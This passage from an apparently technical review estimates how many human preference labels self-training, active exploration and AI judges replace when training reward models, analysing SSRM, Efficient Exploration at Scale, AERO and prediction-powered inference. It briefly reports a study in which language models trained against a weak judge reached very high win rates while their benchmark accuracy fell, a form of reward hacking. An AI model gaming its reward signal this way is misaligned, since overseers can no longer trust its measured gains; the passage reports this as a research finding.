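SSRM follows the loop of pseudo-labeling, filtering and retraining. For the two larger networks, He and colleagues trained preference models, which take the prompt and both answers together and predict the letter of the better answer. The model's confidence is the probability it assigns to that letter. Each round restarts from the original instruction-tuned network and keeps only the pseudo-labels from earlier rounds. It then makes one pass through the data, because further passes would probably cause overfitting.

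The training data combined eight public preference datasets with about 700,000 comparisons, including HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF. He and colleagues treated the existing labels, some written by AI, as the ground truth. They kept one-sixteenth of the labels (43,750) for Llama3-8B and a quarter (175,000) for Gemma-2B, and hid the rest.

Self-training with Llama3-8B accepted about 51,000 pseudo-labels in the first round, 247,000 in the second and 308,000 in the third, out of 656,000 unlabeled pairs. The model's average score on *RewardBench*, which weights four categories equally, rose from 68.83 with the human-labeled subset alone to 78.98, 82.78 and 84.19 after the three rounds. The reference model trained on the full set of labels scored 86.21.

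Gemma-2B started out much weaker, scoring 52.44 with 175,000 labels, which is barely above guessing. Its confidence on most of the remaining pairs was close to 0.5. Three rounds of self-training raised the score to 55.34, 62.24 and then 62.54, compared with 65.76 when trained on all the labels. Its confidence also rose and matched its accuracy more closely, so it was not rising only on pairs the model got wrong.

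He et al. also tested whether the better reward model produces a better language model. They used Gemma reward models to label comparisons, then trained a base Gemma-2B on those labels. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10, the base model scored 1.41 before this training. It scored 1.76 after training on labels from the supervised baseline and 2.29 after training on labels from the SSRM model. There is no matching score for the full-label reference, so we cannot convert this gain into a number of human labels.

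### SSRM: the conversion

For Llama3-8B, the headline reduction in human labels is a factor of 700,000 / 43,750 = 16. SSRM recovered (84.19 − 68.83) / (86.21 − 68.83), or 88%, of the accuracy gap. These figures suggest that SSRM replaced most of the other 656,000 human labels.

An appendix to the paper gives the missing point on the supervised curve. Ordinary training with 175,000 labels scored 83.72, about half a point below SSRM, so matching SSRM would take a little more than 175,000 labels. He and colleagues do not calculate this equivalent. All the equivalents and saving factors that follow are therefore calculated from their published scores, which cover very few points on each curve.

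The simplest way to fill in the curve is to assume that accuracy rises in a straight line between two measured points on a logarithmic label axis:

E = n₁ × (n₂ / n₁)^((M − S(n₁)) / (S(n₂) − S(n₁)))

SSRM's score is 0.47 points above the score at 175,000 labels. Going from 175,000 to 700,000 labels raises the score by 2.49 points, so SSRM achieves 19% of that gain. Interpolating on a log scale, its score is equivalent to using 175,000 × 4^0.19, or about 227,000 labels. Dividing by the 43,750 labels SSRM used gives a saving factor of about 5.2.

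The answer depends somewhat on the interpolation method. A straight line on a linear axis gives 274,000 labels and a factor of 6.3. A power law with an added constant gives 200,000 labels and a factor of 4.6, but it has three parameters and passes through the three points exactly, so no data are left to test the fit. All three factors are far below 16.

The middle point, one additional training run on a quarter of the labels, matters much more. Including it cuts the estimated saving by more than half. Without it, a logarithmic line from 43,750 to 700,000 labels would put the equivalent at 507,000 and the saving factor at 11.6. That line doesn't reflect that ordinary training makes most of its progress early.

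Gemma-2B has no measurement between 175,000 labels and the full run of 700,000. The headline factor is 4, and the gap recovered is 76%. The logarithmic line gives about 501,000 equivalent labels, a factor of about 2.9. (One table in the paper lists 770,000 comparisons for the full run, which would make the factor 3.1.) If Gemma's curve bent as sharply as Llama's, the factor would be only about 1.8. But Gemma learned so little from its first 175,000 labels that most of its curve's rise may come later, which would push the factor toward 4.

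The two models also rank differently depending on the measure. Llama has the higher saving factor, 5.2 against 2.9, which means each of its human labels did the work of more labels. But Gemma saved more labels in total, about 326,000 against Llama's 184,000, because it started with four times as many human labels. A developer paying per label would care about the total saved.

### Why Llama started at one-sixteenth

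He et al. started the two models with different shares of the labels. They gave Llama3-8B one-sixteenth because, with a quarter, it was already within 2.5 points of its full-label score. They took this as a sign of saturation, did not expect unlabeled data to add much, and wanted to leave more room for improvement.

Starting from only 43,750 labels is a sensible way to test whether self-training works at all, since a method can't show a large gain where none is available. But that choice also determines much of the headline result. If SSRM had started from 175,000 labels, the headline factor would have been 4, and even matching the full-label reference would have gained only 2.49 points. At 43,750 labels, accuracy is still rising steeply as labels are added, so any source of additional training signal is likely to help a lot. Ordinary training with four times as many labels closes 86% of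 the gap to the full-label reference, almost as much as SSRM's 88%.

A developer might stop at 43,750 labels if labels are expensive, as in a specialized medical field, and SSRM's gain of 15 points would then be very valuable. A developer who can afford 175,000 labels gets nearly the same score without self-training.

### Savings by category

The average hides large differences between the four categories of RewardBench. The table applies the same logarithmic interpolation to each of them for Llama3-8B.

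| Category | Supervised, 43.75K labels | Supervised, 175K | Supervised, 700K | SSRM, 43.75K | Gap recovered | Equivalent labels | Saving factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.09 | 98.04 | 98.60 | 98.32 | 89% | 350K | 8 |
| Chat Hard | 40.79 | 59.21 | 65.35 | 59.21 | 75% | 175K | 4 |
| Safety | 62.37 | 84.37 | 88.81 | 85.68 | 88% | 263K | 6 |
| Reasoning | 76.11 | 93.26 | 92.07 | 93.57 | 109% | none in range | none |
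| Average | 68.83 | 83.72 | 86.21 | 84.19 | 88% | 227K | 5.2 |

In Chat Hard, which contains trick questions and subtly different answers, SSRM scored exactly as well after its third round as ordinary training with 175,000 labels, so the factor is 4 and no interpolation is needed. After the second round, SSRM scored 64.04, which corresponds to about 521,000 labels and a factor of 12. The Chat Hard score fell by almost five points between those rounds while the average score improved, so the saving in one category depends on when training stops.

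The factor of 8 for Chat is very unreliable because it depends on differences of one or two test pairs. Of the category's 358 pairs, ordinary training with 175,000 labels got 351 right, SSRM got 352 and the full-label reference got 353. One more correct answer would have raised SSRM's saving factor from 8 to 16, and one fewer would have lowered it to 4.

### Sensitivity to the slope

Chat is an extreme case of a general problem. An error in accuracy becomes an error in labels, and the slope of the supervised curve determines how large it is:

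error factor in E = 2^(error in accuracy / accuracy gained per doubling)

Between 43,750 and 175,000 labels, Llama's average score rises by 7.4 points each time the number of labels doubles, so an error of one point in the score changes the equivalent number of human labels by a factor of 1.1. Between 175,000 and 700,000 labels, the score rises by 1.2 points per doubling, so the same error changes the equivalent number by a factor of about 1.75.

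SSRM's score falls at the start of the flat stretch, so the uncertainty is lopsided. A score one point higher would be equivalent to 397,000 labels, a saving factor of 9.1. A score one point lower would fall on the steep stretch and be equivalent to 167,000 labels, a factor of 3.8.

An error of one point is quite possible. Given RewardBench's category sizes, the choice of test prompts alone gives the average a standard error of about 0.7 points. Two-thirds of that variance comes from Chat Hard, which has only 456 of the 2,985 prompts but counts for a quarter of the average. Randomness in training adds more error, and He and colleagues report one score per setting with no estimate of the spread. The supervised scores are uncertain too. If the true score at 175,000 labels were one point higher, the saving factor would again drop to 3.8, and if it were one point lower, the factor would rise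 to 7.2.

SSRM's lead of 0.47 points over ordinary training with 175,000 labels is therefore within the noise. The data support a saving factor of roughly 4, and values up to about 9 remain plausible.

Many reward-model curves are at least as flat as this one. On the summary comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues, where doubling the labels added about 1.1 points, an error of one point in accuracy changes the equivalent number of human labels by a factor of 1.9. Where a doubling adds only 0.7 points, as at the upper end of the power-law example, the factor is 2.7, and researchers would need to measure accuracy to within about 0.2 points to know the equivalent number to within 20%.

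### Flat curves

If ordinary training stops improving as labels are added, the equation S(E) = M(n) may have no solution, or too many. On Kaufmann and colleagues' flat curve, a method that scored 71% would be equivalent to any number of labels from 580 to 5,800.

*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain in accuracy that cannot be converted into a number of labels. The paper trained personalized reward models, which learn each user's preferences from that user's own comparisons, and added pseudo-labels on a shared pool of unlabeled responses. On Reddit summaries, this method reached 70.7% accuracy with 100 labels per user. Training on labels alone gave 69.5% with 100 and 69.0% with 150, and never reached 70.7% in the tested range. Its accuracy curve slopes slightly downward, so extrapolating it would not give a matching number of labels.

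The decline is probably noise, since the scores varied by 1.3 points between random seeds. The range is also narrow, because 150 labels is only 1.5 times 100. The scores are likely flat also because all these models use features from a frozen network that was already a trained reward model, so most of the preference learning had happened before any of the 100 labels were used. The result shows a gain of 1.2 points at equal labels, but this gain can't be converted into a number of labels.

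Extrapolation can produce absurd figures when the curve rises only slightly. In *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) trained language models directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. With Mistral-7B, the standard method DPO had a length-corrected win rate of 17.0% with 611 comparisons and 18.0% with 6,113. Their method reached 26.7% with 611 comparisons plus about 20,800 unpaired responses. The paper's claim that 1% of the data beats 10% is correct for this model, and it supports a saving factor of more than 10 relative to DPO. But if each tenfold increase in comparisons adds one point, DPO would need about three trillion comparisons to reach 26.7%.

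The unpaired responses more likely taught the model something that additional comparisons would not. For example, the trained model's instructions for sewing on a button had the same detailed, step-by-step format as a response in the unpaired data. A gain from better examples of writing is real, but it is misleading to express it as a number of comparisons saved.

### Scores above the full-label reference

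SSRM scored 93.57 on Reasoning, above the full-label reference's 92.07. It recovered 109% of the gap, and no point on the supervised curve is high enough to give an equivalent number of labels. Reporting a lower bound of 700,000 labels, or a saving factor above 16, would be hard to justify here because the supervised score fell from 93.26 to 92.07 as the labels increased from 175,000 to 700,000. SSRM exceeded the supervised peak, at 175,000 labels, by only 0.3 points.

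Each Reasoning score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so neither the fall nor SSRM's lead is much larger than the noise. A network of this size can also score higher than the reference. RewardBench lists another preference model built on Llama3-8B at 94.7 on Reasoning, above both SSRM and He and colleagues' full-label run. A score above the reference can therefore mean that the reference had an unlucky run or a poor training setup.

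The percentage of the gap recovered is least reliable when the gap is small. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on labels from a 1.7-billion-parameter one. One method recovered 1,537.5% of the gap on a safety dataset, and another recovered −1,315.4% on a helpfulness dataset. Such values arise because the gap is the denominator and is close to zero. For example, a gain of 1.5 points over a gap of 0.1 points gives 1,500%. The model with 1,537.5% also scored 0.39 points lower than its weak teacher on a different safety dataset, so the high percentage did not mean it was a better reward model in general.

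If the baseline scores higher than the reference, the denominator becomes negative, and a method that improves on the baseline gets a negative score. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats the measure as invalid in this case and leaves the entry blank. In one of its tests, the weak model (the baseline) had an accuracy of 89.4% and the ceiling (the reference) had an accuracy of 89.1%.

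### Crossing curves

A method can also be better than ordinary training when there are few labels and worse when there are many. Its saving factor is above 1 before the curves cross and below 1 afterward. The average data advantage subtracts the losses from the savings, so a method that saves 2,000 examples over half the band and needs 2,000 more over the other half would average zero. A developer choosing a method would need to know whether their label count falls before or after the crossing.

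Hernandez and colleagues found such a crossing. Pretraining on text helped greatly when there was little Python code to learn from, but their smallest models did better when trained from scratch once they had more than about 100 million characters of code. Some of the small pretrained models never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times as much code as a model of that size could usefully learn from. The researchers call this ossification, because they think pretraining leaves the network in a state that makes it hard to adapt. They did not test whether different training settings would have fixed it.

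The average can also be negative, or cover too narrow a range of accuracy to mean much. On WiC, a task about whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, Le Scao and Rush measured an average advantage of −424 examples, so using the prompt required more data. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension task, the head never did better than always giving the most common answer. The two curves shared almost no range of accuracy, so Le Scao and Rush used the whole region between the curves to get a lower bound of 384 examples, with an uncertainty of 378.

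## Savings that grow or shrink with the number of labels

A saving factor comes from one operating point, but readers often take it as a property of the method, as if a method that turns 5,000 labels into 15,000 would also turn 500,000 into 1.5 million. That holds only if there is a constant k such that

M(n) = S(kn) for every n

On a logarithmic axis, multiplying n by a constant k moves every point sideways by the same distance. If the method saves the same factor of labels at every n, its curve is therefore the supervised curve shifted to the left. If the two curves have different shapes, the factor depends on n.

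### Constant, shrinking and growing factors

Suppose ordinary training follows the power law with a constant, error = c + a·n^(−b), and a new method approaches the same floor c. If the method makes every label worth k labels under ordinary training, its error is c + a·(kn)^(−b). The exponent is unchanged, E = kn, and the saving factor is k at every n.

A method may instead add a fixed amount of information, worth D labels, however many labels people supply. Then E = n + D, and

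saving factor = 1 + D/n

This shrinks toward 1 as n grows.

A method can also have a steeper curve, with error c + a′·n^(−b′) and b′ larger than b. Setting the two errors equal gives a·E^(−b) = a′·n^(−b′), and therefore

E = (a/a′)^(1/b) · n^(b′/b)

saving factor = (a/a′)^(1/b) · n^(b′/b − 1)

The factor now grows as a power of n. If b′ is twice b, doubling the labels doubles the factor.

The table shows three invented methods that all have a saving factor of 5 at 10,000 labels.

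| Human labels | Every label worth 5 | 40,000 labels added | Exponent 1.5 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 41 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 1.4 | 16 |
| 1,000,000 | 5 | 1.04 | 50 |

An experiment at 10,000 labels could not distinguish the three cases. At a million labels, the first would save 4 million labels, the second 40,000 and the third 49 million.

The transfer experiments of Hernandez and colleagues come close to the fixed-amount case. When Python data was scarce, the amount of it that pretraining on text could replace grew only as the 0.18th power of the amount available. With ten times as much Python data, pretraining therefore replaced 1.5 times as many characters, while the data multiplier fell by a factor of 6.6. When half of the pretraining data was code in other languages, the exponent was 0.096, so the savings were even closer to a fixed amount.

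Self-training and AI labels probably behave similarly, because collecting more human labels doesn't enlarge the pool of unlabeled pairs or improve the AI judge. He et al. expected the same of SSRM when they reduced the share of labeled data for Llama to one-sixteenth.

The saving factor grows only if the method's labels become increasingly useful relative to ordinary ones, which can happen when the method chooses which questions to ask. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) contrasts passive learning, which needs on the order of 1/ε labels to reach an error of ε, with binary search, which needs on the order of log(1/ε). Suppose every point on a line is labeled 0 if it falls below an unknown cutoff and 1 if it falls above. Locating the cutoff to within 1% takes about 100 randomly placed labels, or 7 if each question halves the remaining interval. Locating it to within 0.1% takes about 1,000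 random labels, or 10 chosen by halving. The saving factor rises from about 14 to 100 because most random questions land far from the cutoff, where the answer is already known.

Binary search relies on every answer being correct, but human preferences are noisy. *Activized Learning* (2011), a theoretical paper, notes that if a guarantee describes the noise only by its overall rate, the best possible saving is a constant factor. A saving factor that grows with the number of labels requires stronger assumptions about where the noise occurs. Such growth is therefore theoretically possible for human comparisons, but not guaranteed.

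### The first experiments with language models

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) tested whether choosing which answers to compare reduces the number of comparisons needed to train a reward model. They kept the language model, Gemini Nano, fixed and trained only a small reward model on top of it. For each prompt, Gemini Nano wrote 100 answers, and an algorithm chose two of them for comparison. A simulator built on the larger Gemini Pro picked the better answer in place of a person. To measure progress, the researchers used the reward model for best-of-100 sampling and computed the win rate against ordinary Gemini Nano answers on 2,048 new prompts.

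The passive method compared two random answers. The most successful method, double Thompson sampling, used an ensemble of ten small reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points. It drew one model at random and took the answer that model scored highest, then drew models again until one scored a different answer highest, so both answers had some chance of being the best. It needed about a tenth as many comparisons to match the passive method's win rate at 30,000 comparisons.

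Dwaracherla and colleagues inferred from the bend in their plots that the advantage grows with the amount of data, though they called the plots inconclusive. They speculated that with billions of interactions the saving could reach several orders of magnitude.

A plateau in the passive curve could produce the same bend. All the win-rate curves appeared to level off, which the researchers attribute to the reward model's limited capacity. If passive training levels off at a lower win rate than the better method, the saving factor rises without limit as the better method approaches that level, even if the better method is learning less and less from each comparison. Above that level, no number of passive comparisons can match the better method.

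### *Efficient Exploration at Scale*

Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (March 2026), by Asghari, Chute and colleagues, extended this work to training the language model itself. The experiments used Gemma 9B, a model with nine billion parameters, and about 200,000 prompts. The researchers compared four algorithms:

- Offline RLHF collects all its comparisons on answers from the starting model, trains a reward model on them, and then trains the language model.
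- Periodic RLHF stops after every 400 batches of comparisons and retrains both models on all the data so far. It then collects new comparisons on answers from the updated language model.
- Online RLHF updates both models after every batch of 64 comparisons. For each prompt, the current language model writes 16 answers, and the algorithm submits two of them at random.
- Information-directed exploration also updates after every batch, but it chooses which two of the 16 answers to submit.

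To make this choice, the last algorithm adds an ensemble of 100 small networks to the reward model, which increases the number of parameters by well under 5%. Each member gives its own probability that answer A beats answer B. The algorithm submits the pair on which these probabilities vary most:

chosen pair = the pair (A, B) with the largest variance of P(A beats B) across the ensemble

This rule separates two reasons for a prediction near 50%. If every member gives a probability of 0.5, the variance is zero, and people are probably split on the pair. If half the members give 0.1 and the other half 0.9, the average is still 0.5 but the variance is 0.16, and a human label would help show which half is wrong. The quantity p(1 − p), computed from the average prediction, is 0.25 in both cases, so it would not distinguish them.

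In one of the paper's examples, the prompt is to classify a remark about water intake as positive or negative. The pair of answers with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", so labeling which is better would teach the model almost nothing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral."

In the 2024 experiments, a similar variance rule led at first but later fell well behind double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suspected that it wasted comparisons on answers already known to be poor. This waste may matter less when the language model improves throughout training and writes fewer poor answers.

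Information-directed exploration saves labels by asking more informative questions and by asking them about the current language model's answers. It is neither self-training nor AI labeling. The reward model never trains on its own predictions, and every comparison it learns from counts toward the label total.

### The measured tenfold saving

Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to reach a win rate for which offline RLHF needed more than 200,000. This is a saving factor of more than 10, measured by win rate rather than reward-model accuracy.

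Choosing better pairs to label accounts for only part of the factor. Periodic and online RLHF also beat offline RLHF, though by less, so some of the saving comes from collecting comparisons on newer answers. The online algorithms also add a small positive constant, called an affirmative nudge, to each training signal. Without it, performance collapsed partway through training. The exploring reward model also computes its scores with a small multilayer network, while the others use a single linear layer. Comparing it with online RLHF, using the same scoring network for both, would isolate the value of choosing the pairs.

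A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human data simulated all the human choices in the comparisons, and it also scored the win rates. According to the 2024 paper, which shares several authors with this one, the simulator in such a design is far larger than the model in training because human preferences may be more complex than a reward model can represent.

The factor of 10 therefore measures how quickly each algorithm learns the simulator's preferences, including any quirks that people don't share. An algorithm that keeps submitting new kinds of answers might find those quirks sooner than one that only uses answers from the starting model. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a weak judge, a small DeBERTa model, both labeled the pairs and scored the results, some language models reached win rates above 90% while their accuracy on standard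 benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. A simulator based on Gemini 1.5 Pro is much harder to exploit, but showing that people see the same improvement would still require a test with human raters.

### The projected thousandfold saving

Asghari and colleagues also projected that exploration with one million labels would match offline RLHF with one billion, a saving factor of 1,000. To get this figure, they fitted the same formula to the win rates of both algorithms:

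w(n) = 1 − 0.5·(n/a)^(−b)

The win rate is 50% when n = a and approaches 100% as n grows. In other words, the share of comparisons the trained model loses falls as a power law with no floor. Let a₀ and b₀ be the constants for offline RLHF, and a₁ and b₁ those for exploration. The win rates are equal when (E/a₀)^(−b₀) = (n/a₁)^(−b₁), so

E = a₀ · (n/a₁)^(b₁/b₀)

saving factor = E/n = C · n^(b₁/b₀ − 1)

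where C combines the other constants. This is the steeper-exponent case again, and the two published factors are enough to find the ratio of the exponents. Between 20,000 and one million labels, n grows by a factor of 50 and the saving factor grows by a factor of 100:

50^(b₁/b₀ − 1) = 100

b₁/b₀ = 1 + ln(100)/ln(50) ≈ 2.2

The exploration exponent must therefore be about 2.2 times the offline exponent. Doubling the number of labels used for exploration would then have the same effect as multiplying the number of offline labels by 4.5.

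The researchers found the tenfold saving by comparing training runs they had carried out, but they estimated the thousandfold saving by extending the offline curve from 200,000 labels to one billion, 5,000 times as many. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review of the paper, calls the improvement within the simulator solid and notes that the 1,000x figure comes from fitted curves rather than measurement.

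The projection is very sensitive to the exponents. If the saving is fixed at a factor of 10 for 20,000 labels, a ratio of the exponents 10% lower would give a factor of about 430 at one million labels, and a ratio 10% higher would give about 2,300. Fits to learning curves often leave exponents uncertain by more than 10%. If the curves were parallel on the logarithmic axis, the factor would still be 10 at one million labels.

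The formula also assumes that both algorithms approach a win rate of 100%. If both leveled off at the same lower rate, the projection would change little, because refitting the curves would raise both exponents in about the same proportion. But offline RLHF may well level off at a lower rate than exploration, because it learns only from comparisons of the starting model's answers. Once exploration passed that rate, no number of offline labels would be enough to match it. If exploration had the lower ceiling instead, E would stop growing and the saving factor would shrink in proportion to 1/n.

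A much smaller extrapolation could test the trend. The fitted relationship predicts a factor of 20 at about 36,000 labels. Testing that prediction would require an offline run on about 720,000 labels, which would take more computing but no additional annotators if a simulator supplied the labels.

### Related experiments in 2026

No one appears to have published a replication of the tenfold result as of early December 2026. Several papers test related ways of choosing comparisons, with mixed results.

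Oh and colleagues tested a selection method in online DPO, in which every comparison is between the language model's current answers, using models of up to 7 billion parameters. The method chose prompts on which the model's answers varied most, then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. It gave no consistent gain in win rate and did no better than random selection in most tests, while each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. This is strong evidence against that selection rule. It is weak evidence against choosing pairs on which an ensemble disagrees, because a large predicted difference usually means that the model already gives one answer a high probability of winning.

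Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that their method had a win rate of 74.1% after three rounds of training, against 72.5% for DPO. They do not convert this modest gain into a number of labels saved.

*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) has enough data points to check roughly whether a saving factor changes with the number of labels. In its method, an ensemble of reward models votes on the best of 20 answers to each prompt. If the vote is divided, the method requests a label from an oracle, a fixed reward model that stands in for people. If the ensemble mostly agrees, it supplies a pseudo-label. These pseudo-labels train the language model but never the ensemble, so that the ensemble does not reinforce its own errors. AERO therefore combines better selection of prompts to label with substitute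 labels.

The table shows Llama-3-8B's length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark with a separate judge. The numbers of oracle labels are in parentheses. SEA is an earlier method that also uses an ensemble to choose pairs.

| Method | First checkpoint | Second checkpoint | Third checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 37.0% (12,800) | 39.5% (25,600) | 40.5% (38,400) |
| SEA | 40.6% (9,300) | 42.1% (18,300) | 44.4% (27,300) |
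| AERO | 40.6% (6,600) | 40.9% (12,500) | 44.4% (18,300) |

AERO's saving factor relative to SEA, estimated by logarithmic interpolation between SEA's scores, is 1.4 at the first checkpoint, 0.9 at the second and 1.5 at the third. With only one training run per method, these values are compatible with a constant factor, slow growth or slow decline.

Relative to online DPO, the factor is at least 5.8 at the first checkpoint, where AERO had already passed online DPO's final score. At the third checkpoint, the lower bound is only 2.1, because online DPO stopped at 38,400 labels and never came near 44.4%. The true factor may have grown between the two checkpoints, but measuring it would require a much longer baseline run.

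## How many human labels one AI label is worth

A saving factor describes a whole method, but a developer using AI labels would often prefer an exchange rate between AI and human labels. If a language model labels 100,000 pairs, for example, the developer wants to know how many human comparisons would have improved the reward model as much. The answer depends on the kind of mistakes the language model makes. Random mistakes make each label worth less, but the exchange rate stays the same however many labels there are. If the language model repeats a mistake on every similar pair, the total value of its labels has a limit that more labels can't raise.

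### Random errors

Suppose people choose answer A over answer B with probability p, and a labeler reports that choice but accidentally flips it with probability e. The share of labels that favor A is then

q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

When p rises by one point, q rises by only 1 − 2e points. The flips weaken the signal by that factor, but individual labels scatter around q as much as before. Since the number of labels needed to detect a signal grows with the square of the noise divided by the signal, a noisy label carries this fraction of a clean label's information:

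value of a noisy label = (1 − 2e)² × p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))

When people are almost evenly split, p and q are both close to 0.5, and the value is about (1 − 2e)². With e = 0.10, that is 0.8² = 0.64, so 100 noisy labels are worth 64 clean ones. With e = 0.25, it is 0.5² = 0.25, so it takes four noisy labels to replace one clean label. Noise lowers the value more for pairs with a clear winner. If 90% of people prefer A and e is 0.10, q is 0.82 and the value falls to 0.39, because half of the labels that favor B are then accidental flips.

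Wu's experiments with swapped labels in HH-RLHF allow a rough check. Swapping 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels should reduce the dataset's effective size to 64%, 36% or 16% of the original, which is equivalent to halving it 0.6, 1.5 or 2.6 times. The smaller network's accuracy fell by 0.9, 2.5 and 4.5 points, or 1.4 to 1.7 points per halving, which is a plausible slope for a reward model's learning curve.

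Human labels are noisy too, so the fair comparison is between one noisy source and another. Suppose each person sides with the majority at the same fixed rate, and the judge does so at a rate of its own. On pairs whose winner is hard to predict, an AI label is then worth roughly

((2 × judge–human agreement − 1) / (2 × human–human agreement − 1))²

human labels. If two people agree on 73% of pairs, a judge that agrees with them on 68% is worth 0.61 human labels per label. At 73% it is worth exactly one. At 76% it is worth 1.3, because it reports the majority view more reliably than a single person does.

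The formula needs precise agreement rates. In *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), two annotators checked an AI judge on 50 pairs per task. On helpfulness, the annotators agreed with each other on 80% of pairs and with the judge on 72% and 76%, which makes one AI label worth 0.64 human labels. On summaries, they agreed with each other on 60% and with the judge on 78% and 66%, which makes one AI label worth 4.8. With only 50 pairs, each agreement rate has a standard error of about six percentage points, so neither estimate is reliable.

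### Errors the judge repeats

A judge biased toward long answers applies that bias to every pair it labels. As its labels accumulate, the reward model learns the bias more exactly, and the model's accuracy on human test pairs approaches A_J, the accuracy of a model that has learned the judge's preferences perfectly. If n* is the number of human labels that gives the same accuracy, so that S(n*) = A_J, then all the judge's labels together are worth at most n* human labels, however many pairs it labels.

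In the earlier power-law example (c = 0.25, a = 0.8, b = 0.3), suppose AI labels reduce the error at the same pace as human labels but approach an accuracy of 70% instead of 75%. Their error after N labels is then 0.30 + 0.8·N^(−0.3).

| AI labels | Accuracy | Equivalent human labels | Human labels per AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 59.9% | 260 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 65.0% | 1,010 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 67.5% | 2,640 | 0.026 |
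| 1,000,000 | 68.7% | 4,860 | 0.005 |
| No limit | 70.0% | 10,300 | 0 |

The average value of an AI label falls by a factor of about 50 between the first row and the fourth, so one AI label is not worth a fixed number of human labels. A developer who already has 50,000 human labels is past the cap, and adding AI labels with equal weight would probably lower accuracy.

The cap rises steeply with the quality of the judge. In the same example, a limit of 72% would raise it from 10,300 human labels to about 57,000, and a limit of 74% to 2.2 million. There is no cap if the judge's limit is above the level where the human curve flattens. An exchange rate measured with one judge is therefore a poor estimate of the rate for a slightly better judge.

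The limit A_J can also differ from the judge's agreement rate, because training averages out the judge's accidental mistakes. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee and colleagues found that their smallest judge, PaLM 2 XS, agreed with human labels on 62.7% of summary pairs, while a reward model trained on its labels was 66.4% accurate. The two figures come from different samples, and the judge's sample included only pairs that annotators were confident about, so the real improvement may be larger.

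### Asking more judges

The evidence suggests that most of a judge's mistakes are not random, so a developer could not remove most of them by asking several times and taking a vote. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini changed only 8% of its verdicts when asked again with random sampling. Even if all of those changes were errors, the labels would keep (1 − 2 × 0.08)² ≈ 71% of their information.

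*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tests juries made of repeated votes by one model. On LLMBar, a set of answer pairs for testing judges, a single vote by the small model Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time, and a majority of five votes was right 48.2%. A formula that assumed independent errors predicted the accuracy of such juries with a median error of 7.8 points, compared with 0.8 for one that allowed for shared errors. Stronger judges were still biased, though less so. For example, MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order of the two answers was swapped.

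Different models also share errors. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, asked 32 models to label items in three language-inference tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Many people had already labeled each item, so the researchers could compare the models' votes with the split of human opinion. The votes of m randomly chosen people have an expected squared error of J/m, where J is the expected squared error for one person. A panel of models with error E is therefore worth J/E people.

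On the three tasks, the 32 models together were worth 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people per item. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar models raised these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

The figures measure how well a panel describes opinion on one item, which differs from its value as training data. Most preference datasets have one human label per pair, but a panel worth three people may not train a better reward model than those single labels do. One person's accidental mistakes differ from pair to pair, so training averages them out, while a mistake shared by 32 models is more likely to recur on similar pairs, where the reward model can learn it.

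### Combining both sources: prediction-powered inference

A small set of human labels can reveal how biased the judge is. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses such a set to correct an estimate based on many AI labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the version for AI judges:

estimate = judge's average on pairs without human labels − (judge's average − human average on pairs with both)

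Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer a new language model to an old one. An AI judge prefers the new model in 60% of 10,000 comparisons. In another 500 comparisons, which people have also labeled, the judge prefers the new model 58% of the time and people prefer it 52% of the time. The judge's figure is six points too high on those 500, so subtracting six points from 60% gives a corrected estimate of 54%. The correction is unbiased however poor the judge is, but a poor judge makes the estimate less precise.

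The effective sample size is the number of human labels that would give the same precision on their own. Let n be the number of human labels, N the number of pairs with only an AI label, and r the correlation between the judge's labels and people's. With the best possible weight on the AI labels,

effective sample size = n × 1 / (1 − r²·N/(N + n))

The AI labels account for a share r² of the variance in the human labels. Averaging over a very large number N of AI labels removes almost all of that share, but only averaging over the human labels reduces the rest. With r = 0.7 and unlimited AI labels, the gain is 1/(1 − 0.49) = 1.96, so the AI labels at most about double the effective number of human labels. With equal numbers of AI and human labels (N = n), the gain is only 1.32.

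A correlation of 0.7 is high for preferences. When each answer wins half the time, the correlation r equals twice the agreement rate minus one, so r = 0.7 requires 85% agreement. An agreement rate of 78% gives r = 0.56 and a maximum gain of 1.46. Even a perfect predictor of majority opinion would match a random InstructGPT labeler only about 84% of the time, which gives a maximum gain of 1.86.

The gain also depends on the weight. If a developer applies the full correction, the gain with unlimited AI labels is 0.25 divided by the rate at which the judge and human disagree. At 25% disagreement there is no gain, and above that the developer would do better to ignore the judge.

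### Why a reward model is different

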